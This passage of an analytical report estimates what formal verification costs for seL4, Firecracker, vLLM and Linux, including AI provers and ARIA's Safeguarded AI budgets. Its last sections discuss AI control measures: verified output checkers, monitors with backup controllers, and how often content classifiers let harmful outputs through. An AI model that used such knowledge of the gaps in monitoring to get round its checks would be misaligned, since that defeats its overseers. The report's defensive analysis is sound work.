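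The Signal researchers report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications", whereas seL4's two specifications took about 2 per cent of the labour. The Signal project is therefore the best evidence so far that specification takes the largest share of human work once AI writes the proofs. It doesn't show that specification now takes more work in total, because more than half of the project's 0.7 person-years is between 0.35 and 0.7, which is close to the 0.5 that seL4's specifications took.

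The projects recorded their costs in such different ways that nobody can rank them by price.

| Target | AI system | Result | What people supplied | Time or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 theorems (Zhang and colleagues) | AutoReal-Prover | 341 of 660 proved | Theorem statements, definitions, helper lemmas | Runs locally, no fee per attempt |
| Move borrow checker (Lean FRO) | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 39,000 lines of Lean | Direction and new proof strategies | 27 working days |
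| Cryptographic library (*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*) | CryptoProver | Functional correctness | Contracts, trusted library, order of proofs | 11.4 agent hours |
| Rust cryptography (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*) | Several frontier models | Proofs of standard algorithms | Automation and detailed prompts | A few dollars per line |
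| Signal harness (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Agents built on Gemini | Four security properties, down to machine code | Scope, guidance and review of every specification | Four weeks, computing cost undisclosed |

The people who ran these projects also wrote the original accounts of them, as Hickey did for his five weeks of directing agents. Anyone with the files can rerun the proof checker to confirm part of what they report, but there is no such check for the reported hours or costs.

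### seL4 priced by the proof goal

In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) estimate what it would cost to prove seL4 with AI. They count about 70,000 proof goals in the kernel's verification. The project's full history contains about 140,000 different goals, because engineers revised many of them as the code and specifications changed. An AI prover called AxProverBase had cost an average of $12.60 per problem on several benchmarks. At that price, 70,000 goals would cost $882,000 and 140,000 would cost $1.76 million.

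The human proofs about seL4 took 11 person-years. That comes to $1.53 million at $139,000 per person-year, the rate implied by the team's published prices, or $3.3 million at an illustrative current rate of $300,000. The AI bill for 70,000 goals is therefore 58 per cent of the human cost at the old rate and 27 per cent at the current one.

The estimate for 140,000 goals is 15 per cent higher than the human cost at the old rate, but this comparison overstates the relative cost of AI. The larger count includes goals from changes made after the original proof, while the 11 person-years exclude the labour for those changes. If the 70,000 goals also include later security proofs, a comparison based on them has the same bias to a lesser degree.

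Xu and colleagues built an agent, AoA, to lower the price. Most agents edit a proof as text and find errors by line number. Each edit moves the lines below it, so the agent has to look up the errors again, which means paying to send the whole conversation back to the language model. AoA stores the proof as a tree and records at each step the goal that remains to be proved. It also leaves small logical steps to older automatic provers, which do them more efficiently. On problems that both agents solved, AoA cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than Amazon's Isabelle Agent.

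This saving would reduce the $882,000 to between $188,000 and $383,000. That is a rough estimate at most, because Xu and colleagues measured the saving against Amazon's agent, while the $12.60 figure is for AxProverBase.

### When the prover fails

These totals are based on the assumption that the AI proves every goal it attempts. AxProverBase solved only 54 per cent of PutnamBench, a collection of university-level competition problems. People would have to prove any goals an AI prover could not, and the totals should include the cost of their labour.

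The table below prices 70,000 goals, assuming that the unsolved ones take people as long as an average goal. AoA's 89.2 per cent success rate comes from NTP4VC-Pearl, a benchmark of program verification goals. Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, solved 99.4 per cent of PutnamBench at an average of $68 per problem.

| Who proves the goals | Share AI proves | AI bill | Total with people at $139,000 a year | Total with people at $300,000 a year |
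|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | – | – | $1.53 million | $3.30 million |
| AxProverBase, then people | 54% | $0.88 million | $1.59 million | $2.40 million |
| AoA, then people | 89.2% | $0.19–0.38 million | $0.35–0.55 million | $0.54–0.74 million |
| Aleph, then people | 99.4% | $4.76 million | $4.77 million | $4.78 million |

At the old labour rate, AxProverBase would save nothing. Aleph would leave almost no work for people, but it would cost more than paying people to do the work at either rate. Only AoA would produce a large saving, and its row combines a success rate, a base price and a discount that each come from a different set of problems.

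Goals that an AI prover fails to prove are probably harder than average for people too. If the 46 per cent that AxProverBase failed on took people twice the average time, people would still do 92 per cent of the work, and the AI would have replaced only 8 per cent of it for $882,000. A success rate measured in theorems can greatly overstate the labour saved, and AutoReal-Prover's 51.67 per cent could do so for the same reason.

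The human labour in seL4's proofs costs an average of about $22 per goal at the old labour rate and $47 at the new one. To pay for itself, an AI prover that costs $12.60 per attempt must replace at least 58 per cent of that labour at the old rate, or 27 per cent at the new one. At AoA's estimated $2.70 to $5.50 per goal, replacing 12 to 25 per cent is enough even at the old rate.

Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of difficult work. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that one system solved nine of 353 open problems in mathematics, with computing costs of a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost that much, the total spending per solved problem was about 39 times as high. Few goals in a kernel proof are as hard as an open math problem, but a funder should still ask whether a quoted average includes the failures.

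### Why benchmark averages may mislead

Xu and colleagues expect real verification to cost substantially more than mathematics benchmarks suggest, because it involves many goals and engineers keep revising them. Both reasons concern the number of goals, which their calculation already includes. The price they use for each goal may well be too high. At 1,800 working hours a year, seL4's engineers spent about 17 minutes per goal on average, so many goals must have been trivial. Few people could solve a competition problem in that time.

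A few hard goals could push the total back up. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph solved all 672 PutnamBench problems in a later run. The company first limited spending to $100 per problem, then raised the limit in steps for the unsolved ones, and the most expensive problem cost $1,468.74. If 1 per cent of seL4's goals cost $1,000 each, those 700 goals would add about $700,000 to the $882,000 that all 70,000 would cost at $12.60 each.

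In the same run, Aleph found and corrected errors in the formal statements of 28 problems, about 4 per cent of the total. It could do this because it also had the original problems in English. A new verification project usually has no such reference, so a false goal is harder to detect.

The estimate also assumes somebody has already stated all 70,000 goals. For a new kernel, someone would first have to find the invariants. Finding and proving them took about 6.4 of seL4's 11 person-years, but nobody recorded how much time each took. If nearly all of it went into finding them, an AI that only proves goals someone has already stated would replace about 4.6 person-years, worth $640,000 at the old rate. AxProverBase would then cost more than the people it replaced. Agents such as CryptoProver write their own internal specifications, which suggests AI can take over part of this work. But they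 have mostly done so for cryptography, where one function's correctness depends little on data that the rest of the program changes.

Results on code with publicly available proofs may also overstate the AI's ability. Models can be trained on seL4's proofs, including the helper lemmas and invariants that took its engineers years to find. The results for Signal and the Move borrow checker are more convincing in this respect because no complete proof existed to copy, although the Signal team could draw on earlier proofs about parts of the code.

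The SymCrypt work offers a rough check on the price of $12.60 per goal. For seL4, $882,000 spread over 8,700 lines of C is about $101 per line. At $3 per line, a plausible reading of "a few dollars", the same amount of Rust cryptography would cost about $26,000, or one thirty-fourth as much. Some of the difference must come from the software, since cryptographic algorithms, like compilers, are easier to verify than kernels. But human labour per line differed only about fivefold between the CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel, which leaves a sevenfold gap. That gap suggests that $12.60 is too high for a typical goal, or that the price per line leaves out human work.

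A funder could reasonably expect AI to reduce proof labour severalfold on software with a published standard and few shared invariants. For a kernel, the figures are consistent with a saving of anywhere from zero to more than three-quarters, and the evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

### A trial on the next change to seL4

The seL4 developers could narrow that range at modest cost by giving the same code and prose description to two teams the next time they plan a substantial change to the kernel. One team would update the proofs in the usual way. The other would use AI agents, with models trained before the change and no access to the first team's work. Since the developers need the human proof anyway, they would pay extra only for the second team.

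Both teams would log their hours separately for finding invariants, writing proofs, changing specifications and reviewing. The AI team would also record all the computing it used, including on failed attempts. An independent reviewer would then check that the two sets of theorems guarantee the same things, so that neither team could win by proving less.

A change like reply capabilities, which took a person-year to re-verify ($139,000 to $300,000 at the rates used here), would be a demanding test. Past costs would be a poor guide to upkeep if the AI team's labour and computing together cost a tenth of that, but would still be useful if they cost more than half. A single change could be unrepresentative, so the developers would need to repeat the comparison on several, including a few easy ones.

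seL4's existing proofs would help the AI team in such a trial, which makes it a test of upkeep. To test the cost of a first proof, a funder could commission about 5,000 lines of new, closely connected code that has no public proof. At 1.6 person-years per thousand lines, past projects suggest about 8 person-years for a proof of functional correctness. The AI team would have to start from the code and a prose description, and find its own invariants. The funder could also plant known errors in the code and in the draft specifications, as Google's team did with Signal's two old bugs, and count how many the agents and reviewers caught.

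## Estimates for the software an AI system depends on

An AI model runs on several layers of ordinary software. An inference engine loads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and turns each request into arithmetic for accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. The engine runs on an operating system, usually Linux. If several customers share a machine, a virtual machine monitor can give each of them what looks like a separate computer. An isolation kernel such as seL4 can also keep programs apart, with far less code. People wrote all of this software as source code, so seL4's costs are a starting point for estimating what proofs about it would cost.

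### Counting the lines

Klein and colleagues put seL4 on the order of 10,000 lines of code, and a new isolation kernel would probably be about as long. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals gives 27 person-years for seL4 and 9,300 lines, which matches 8,700 lines of C plus 600 of assembly. ARIA doesn't explain the 27 person-years, but adding 4 for the integrity and confidentiality proofs to the usual estimate of 22.7 gives 26.7.

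Firecracker is a small virtual machine monitor from Amazon. *Firecracker* says it was written to replace QEMU, which is more flexible and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Open Hub's *firecracker (microvm)* counted 102,574 lines in February 2026, of which 79 per cent were Rust and 18 per cent Python. The Python is probably nearly all tests, because in 2022 Sokrates' *firecracker-microvm / firecracker* counted 12,983 lines of Python in tests and only 194 in the product. The Rust comes to about 81,000 lines. Sokrates counted 52,704 lines of Rust in the product, so either Firecracker has since grown by about half or the newer figure includes test code that Sokrates left out.

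The inference engine here is vLLM, which is open source and widely used. Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), a report for venture capital investors, counted 785,645 lines of Python and about 32,000 of C++ and its header files. If the 256,108 lines of tests it also counted are all part of the Python total, about 560,000 lines remain. This is probably too low for an engine and its accelerator code, because Codeego's table has no row for CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips, and the count leaves out PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to run models.

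The technology blogger sk ran four counting programs on the 30 June 2026 version of the Linux kernel for *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The 43 million lines in the title, also reported in Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), include blank lines, comments and documentation. The kernel has about 28.4 million lines of code in C, assembly and Rust, so an estimate based on the 43 million figure would be about 50 per cent too high.

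### Prices at seL4's rates

The earlier tables used $300,000 per person-year as an illustrative current rate. ARIA's budgets allow a rough check, because ARIA expects its cybersecurity teams to spend nearly all their money on people and computing. A team of two with £2.5 million would have £1.1 million left after spending £1.4 million on computing, or £440,000 per person-year over 15 months. The same calculation for a team of four with £3.5 million gives £420,000. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, both are close to $570,000. These figures include overheads and pay for unusually skilled people, but $300,000 still looks low. At ARIA's implied rate, the prices below would nearly double.

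| Software | Lines of code | Person-years | Repeat cost ($276 per line) | First-time cost ($783 per line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernel | 10,000 | 9–26 | $2.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Firecracker | 81,000 | 74–211 | $22 million | $63 million |
| vLLM | 560,000 | 515–1,460 | $154 million | $438 million |
| Linux kernel | 28.4 million | 26,000–74,000 | $7.8 billion | $22 billion |

The isolation kernel is the only row that needs no extrapolation, because it is about the same size as the kernel the prices are based on. It is also the row a funder is least likely to have to pay for, since seL4 already exists and is open source. The price applies only if seL4 is unsuitable and someone needs a new kernel.

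For the larger systems, the first-time column overstates the labour needed for general tools, because it includes nine person-years of it for every 8,700 lines, although a team would build such tools only once. Both columns also include the labour of writing the code, which other people have already done for Firecracker, vLLM and Linux. On the other hand, seL4's programmers wrote their kernel to suit its proof, unlike the programmers of the other three systems.

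The estimate in Firecracker's row does not cover a proof that customers are isolated from one another. As its developers explain, *Firecracker* relies on KVM, the part of Linux that uses the processor's support for virtual machines. The isolation therefore depends on KVM and the Linux kernel around it, which are in the most expensive row.

Proving less about vLLM could reduce the cost. ARIA's examples of guarantees for this kind of software include keeping weights and prompts secret and keeping customers' data separate. Verve, a small operating system with a proof of safety only, took 0.10 person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, 560,000 lines would take 56 person-years and cost $17 million. This estimate is optimistic because Verve had only 7,550 lines and a design suited to automatic provers.

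A smaller engine could reduce the price much further. Morph's *nano-vLLM* (2026) describes a program that reimplements vLLM's core ideas in 1,200 lines, which would cost between $330,000 and $940,000 at seL4's rates. Much of vLLM's length probably comes from supporting so many models and chips. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that it supports more than 1,000 model designs and 600 types of accelerator. A company that runs one model on one type of chip needs very little of that. But the short engine is written in Python and Triton, a language for accelerator code. A proof about it would have to assume that the libraries, compilers and chips beneath it work correctly, or somebody would have to pay for proofs about those too.

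The total for Linux is mainly a reason not to try to verify all of it. If Linux were one closely connected program and effort grew with the square of its size, the proof would take 117 million person-years. Even at the rate of effort for a repeat proof, it would take more than twice the labour of writing the kernel. A formula in one of the programs that sk ran estimates that writing Linux cost $1.47 billion, and its other outputs imply about 10,900 person-years of work.

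Linux also grows quickly. It gained about 563,000 lines, including blanks and comments, between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2. If two-thirds of those are code, as in the whole kernel, proving the new code would cost over $100 million at the repeat price. This growth was not unusual. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) gives a normal pace of around 400,000 lines every two months.

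ARIA values a robust solution to cyber defence at a trillion pounds a year or more, and $22 billion is small by comparison. But a verified Linux would stop only attacks that exploit faults in Linux, and most of the kernel supports hardware that any given machine lacks. An AI company could get more for its money by confining Linux with a small verified kernel, as the helicopter's engineers did.

### Firecracker, step by step

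Firecracker is the most useful row to work through because the choice of growth model matters for a system of its size, and it is still small enough for someone to try to verify.

Firecracker already exists, so the calculation excludes the 2.2 person-years that seL4's team spent writing its kernel. It also excludes the nine person-years spent on general tools, assuming a team verifying Firecracker can use existing Rust tools such as Aeneas. That leaves 11 person-years of proof and 0.5 of specification from seL4's labour.

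Firecracker has 81,000 lines of code, 9.31 times as many as seL4's 8,700. If labour grows in proportion to size, the proof would take 11 × 9.31 = 102.4 person-years and the specification 0.5 × 9.31 = 4.7. The total is 107 person-years, or $32 million at $300,000 per person-year. If the existing tools were inadequate, spending nine person-years on new ones would add only $2.7 million. Open Hub estimates from the line count that Firecracker took 26 person-years to write, so the proof would take about four times as much labour as the program.

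The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The quadratic model applies only to the proof. The 40 per cent overrun is typical of ordinary software projects, and the doubling allows for a 50 per cent chance that an attempt fails at the end.

| Assumption | Person-years | Cost | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | 107 | $32 million | – |
| 40 per cent overrun | 150 | $45 million | × 1.4 |
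| Even chance of failure | 214 | $64 million | × 2 |
| Proof effort grows with the square of size | 958 | $287 million | × 8.9 |
| Proof labour falls tenfold | 15 | $4.5 million | ÷ 7.2 |
| Square growth and tenfold fall together | 100 | $30 million | × 0.93 |

The total depends most on the growth model, then on how much proof labour falls. For a system the size of Firecracker, the two effects nearly cancel, so a funder who expects both quadratic growth and a tenfold drop in the cost of proof would budget about the same as one who expects neither. For a larger system, quadratic growth would outweigh the saving.

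The quadratic figure is too pessimistic because it treats Firecracker as a single block of closely connected code. *Firecracker* names three parts: the monitor, a model of the devices that each virtual machine can use, and an interface for managing the machines. If these were equal in size and almost independent, the figure would fall from $287 million to $97 million. A pilot could show how independent they are before the funder commits to the rest.

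The $4.5 million also excludes the cost of the AI's computing. The evidence on AI provers suggested a range from about $3 per line for cryptography to $101 per line for a kernel. For 81,000 lines, that adds between $0.2 million and $8.2 million, so computing could cost more than all the remaining human labour.

The base estimate of $32 million has a wide error range even if cost grows linearly with the number of lines. There could be as few as 53,000 lines to verify, Sokrates' count of the product in 2022, or as many as 103,000, if every line in Open Hub's count were included. Past projects took between 0.4 and 1.6 person-years per thousand lines. Combining the extremes gives 21 to 164 person-years, or $6 million to $49 million. At ARIA's implied labour rate, the upper end would be $94 million. Quadratic growth could push the cost above this range and cheap AI proof could push it below, so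 the estimate can do little more than distinguish a project of this kind from one costing $1 million or $1 billion.

None of these figures includes upkeep. Firecracker's developers made 1,015 commits (recorded changes to the code) in the year to February 2026. The seL4 team took two to three days to re-verify the smallest change for which it recorded a time. If every Firecracker commit took that long to re-verify, upkeep would need 9 to 14 person-years annually, or $2.7 million to $4.1 million. Many commits would need no proof work, and some come from a program that automatically updates the libraries Firecracker uses. But others would be much harder to re-verify than that seL4 change.

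vLLM changes far more often. Luu counts 1,918 commits in June 2026, or 64 a day. At two to three days each, a year at that pace would take 205 to 307 person-years of re-verification and cost $61 million to $92 million. Within three years, upkeep would have cost more than the whole original proof at the repeat price. If only one commit in ten affected the proof, the bill would be $6 million to $9 million a year, which is still about the size of two or three ARIA projects.

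### What ARIA's money could buy

The largest published budget to compare with these prices is the £59 million that ARIA announced for Safeguarded AI. The programme page still lists that total, but the agency has changed how it divides the money. ARIA originally planned to keep a powerful AI contained in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees. It set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the machine learning.

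ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for that award, then cancelled the competition as general-purpose AI improved. In November 2025 Dalrymple, then the programme's director, told ARIA that he would more likely than not have selected none of the teams. The £18 million went to verification tools. Another £20 million is for the cybersecurity call, including £2–3 million for a team that attacks the others' software. If that £20 million comes out of the £59 million, about £21 million is left for everything else. ARIA was still taking applications in autumn 2026, with a deadline of 31 October, and the programme ends in 2027.

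These sums are ARIA's budgets, not estimates of what a guaranteed-safe AI system would cost. ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026 contains no such estimate. Dalrymple's £18 million was likewise a budget for developing methods.

The table below shows how many lines the money would cover at different prices if ARIA spent it on nothing else. The $55 price covers only specification and proof, and assumes that proof labour is cut to a tenth and computing is free.

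| Basis | Price per line | £20 million | £59 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first-time cost | $783 | 34,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
| seL4, repeat cost | $276 | 96,000 lines | 284,000 lines |
| Existing code, proof labour cut tenfold | $55 | 480,000 lines | 1.4 million lines |
| Rust cryptography proved by AI | $3 | 8.9 million lines | 26 million lines |

At seL4's first-time cost, the programme's entire £59 million could pay for verifying ten isolation kernels, or Firecracker with a little left over. It couldn't cover vLLM at either of seL4's cost figures. If proof were ten times cheaper, it could cover vLLM twice, but not the upkeep. If proof effort grows with the square of program size and AI doesn't reduce it, the budget would cover one closely connected program of about 42,000 lines.

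At the last row's $3 per line, the same £59 million would cover nearly all of Linux, which is not a credible estimate. The $3 figure comes from short algorithms with published standards, and most of Linux has neither advantage. A funder should ask what kind of code a low price per line came from before applying it to other software.

ARIA asks for verified components rather than whole systems of this size. The components sit at choke points, where a small amount of proved code protects a large amount of unproved code. Its examples include the part of a remote-login server that handles messages from strangers and the path through which an AI model's outputs leave the machine. Components like these could plausibly fit a budget of £2.5–3.5 million per team, even at past prices.

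### Why lines can't price weights or world models

The estimates so far cover the program that runs the model. The model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and replacing them can change every answer without changing a line of that program. A perfect proof about vLLM would show that it does the arithmetic the weights specify, but not that the resulting answer is safe.

seL4's price per line can't be meaningfully applied to a model's weights. Counting each weight as a line would give a meaningless estimate of $1.9 trillion, at seL4's repeat price, for a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A line of C does something that an engineer can describe and use in a proof, while a single weight usually has no meaning apart from the others. seL4's engineers also had an executable specification that closely matched the code, and nobody has such a specification for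 a language model's weights.

Some methods can prove properties of neural networks, but their costs depend on other quantities. ARIA is interested in certificates, mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system behaves as required. The standard example is a Lyapunov function. Suppose a controller should bring a machine to rest at position 0, and each step halves the machine's distance x from there. The function V(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value at every step, which shows, without tracing the machine's path, that it approaches 0 from any starting point.

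Researchers usually can't write V by hand for a neural controller, so they train a second network to act as V. They then have to show that its value falls from every state the machine could be in. The cost of showing this depends on the size of both networks and the number of variables that describe the machine, which a line count doesn't measure. ARIA expects checking a certificate to be far cheaper than finding one, but gives no cost estimate for either.

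The calculation for V also needs a description of how the machine moves, which is a small world model. A model of a power grid or an epidemic, unlike seL4's model of C and the processor, has to come from measurements, and its cost depends on how accurate it must be.

A rough calculation illustrates that cost. Under the formula in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a guarantee that holds with 99 per cent probability over 1,000 steps needs a world model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. If testers compare the model's predictions with reality in independent trials and find no errors, they need about 300,000 trials to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is that low. A model that was wrong once in 100,000 steps would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many trials without an error (0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05).

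If each trial costs $1, as it might when the model describes traffic on a computer network, the testing costs $300,000. At $1,000 per trial, the testing costs $300 million, nearly ten times the base estimate for Firecracker. A trial that involves treating a patient could cost more than $1,000. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the AI will later operate, which is doubtful if the AI changes those conditions.

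In scientific fields where the causes are uncertain, such as climate modelling and epidemiology, ARIA expects that verification may have to target consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency could show only that a model's parts don't contradict one another, not that the model matches the world, so it would not support the kind of safety guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

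### A small checker for an untrusted system

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that nobody has to prove anything about the AI itself, including its weights, if a small verified program checks each output before it can have any effect. CompCert's developers used the same method for register allocation.

The method works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Suppose an AI decides how much power two plants should produce to meet a demand of 100 megawatts, and neither plant can produce more than 60. A checker confirms that the two outputs add up to 100 and that neither exceeds 60. It accepts 55 and 45, and rejects 70 and 30. The checker needs only a few lines of code, and it stays the same however large or opaque the AI becomes.

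The system also needs a way to respond after a rejection. ARIA describes systems in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup controller can take over. If designers keep the monitor and the backup simple, both are ordinary software, and their cost can be estimated per line of code. The main controller can be an unverified neural network.

One of the example projects in ARIA's call applies this idea directly to AI models. A team would build a path with a fixed series of checks that every piece of text and every request to use a tool must go through, and would prove that nothing can bypass it. If the path took 5,000 lines of code, which is only a guess, it would cost $1.4 million at seL4's repeat price or $3.9 million at its first-time price, and a single ARIA team could afford either.

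ARIA calls the resulting guarantee structural, because the proof would not cover whether the checks are correct. In practice, a check on text is often another neural network that classifies content. If that network misses one harmful output in a thousand, and the AI produces a million harmful outputs, about a thousand will get through by the approved route. The cost of a better classifier depends on training data and testing, and can't be estimated from seL4's records.

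The power-plant checker guarantees that supply equals 100 megawatts, but not that demand will be 100 megawatts or that the power lines won't overheat. The world model has to include the demand forecast and the limits of the lines. The checker reduces the amount of code that people have to trust, but not how much they have to know about the grid.

Running the checker can also be expensive. For anything harder than adding two numbers, the AI may have to supply evidence for its answer, such as a proof, and the checker will reject a good answer if the AI can't find that evidence. If each attempt costs c to produce and the checker rejects a share r of them, each accepted output costs c/(1 − r) on average. A rejection rate of 90 per cent therefore raises the cost tenfold. This cost recurs for as long as the system runs, unlike the cost of proving the checker correct.

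The estimate also has to include the hardware the checker runs on. seL4's proofs assume that no attached device, such as an accelerator, overwrites the kernel's memory. Someone would have to show that the accelerator can't reach the checker's memory, which requires a formal description of the chip or of the circuits that restrict its memory access.

Safeguarded AI originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers" of this sort. ARIA now considers timely international agreement less likely and has turned to strengthening society's defences. Without agreement, each developer can weigh the cost of a gatekeeper, including the outputs it rejects, against the cost of going without one.

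ARIA is setting aside £2–3 million of its £20 million call, or 10 to 15 per cent, for an attacking team of security experts who look for faults in programs, because a specification can be incomplete and a list of threats can omit real attacks. Other funders could reserve a similar share for finding wrong assumptions in verified software. ARIA's call does not cover the engineers or doctors, or the measurements, needed to test a model of a power grid or a human body.
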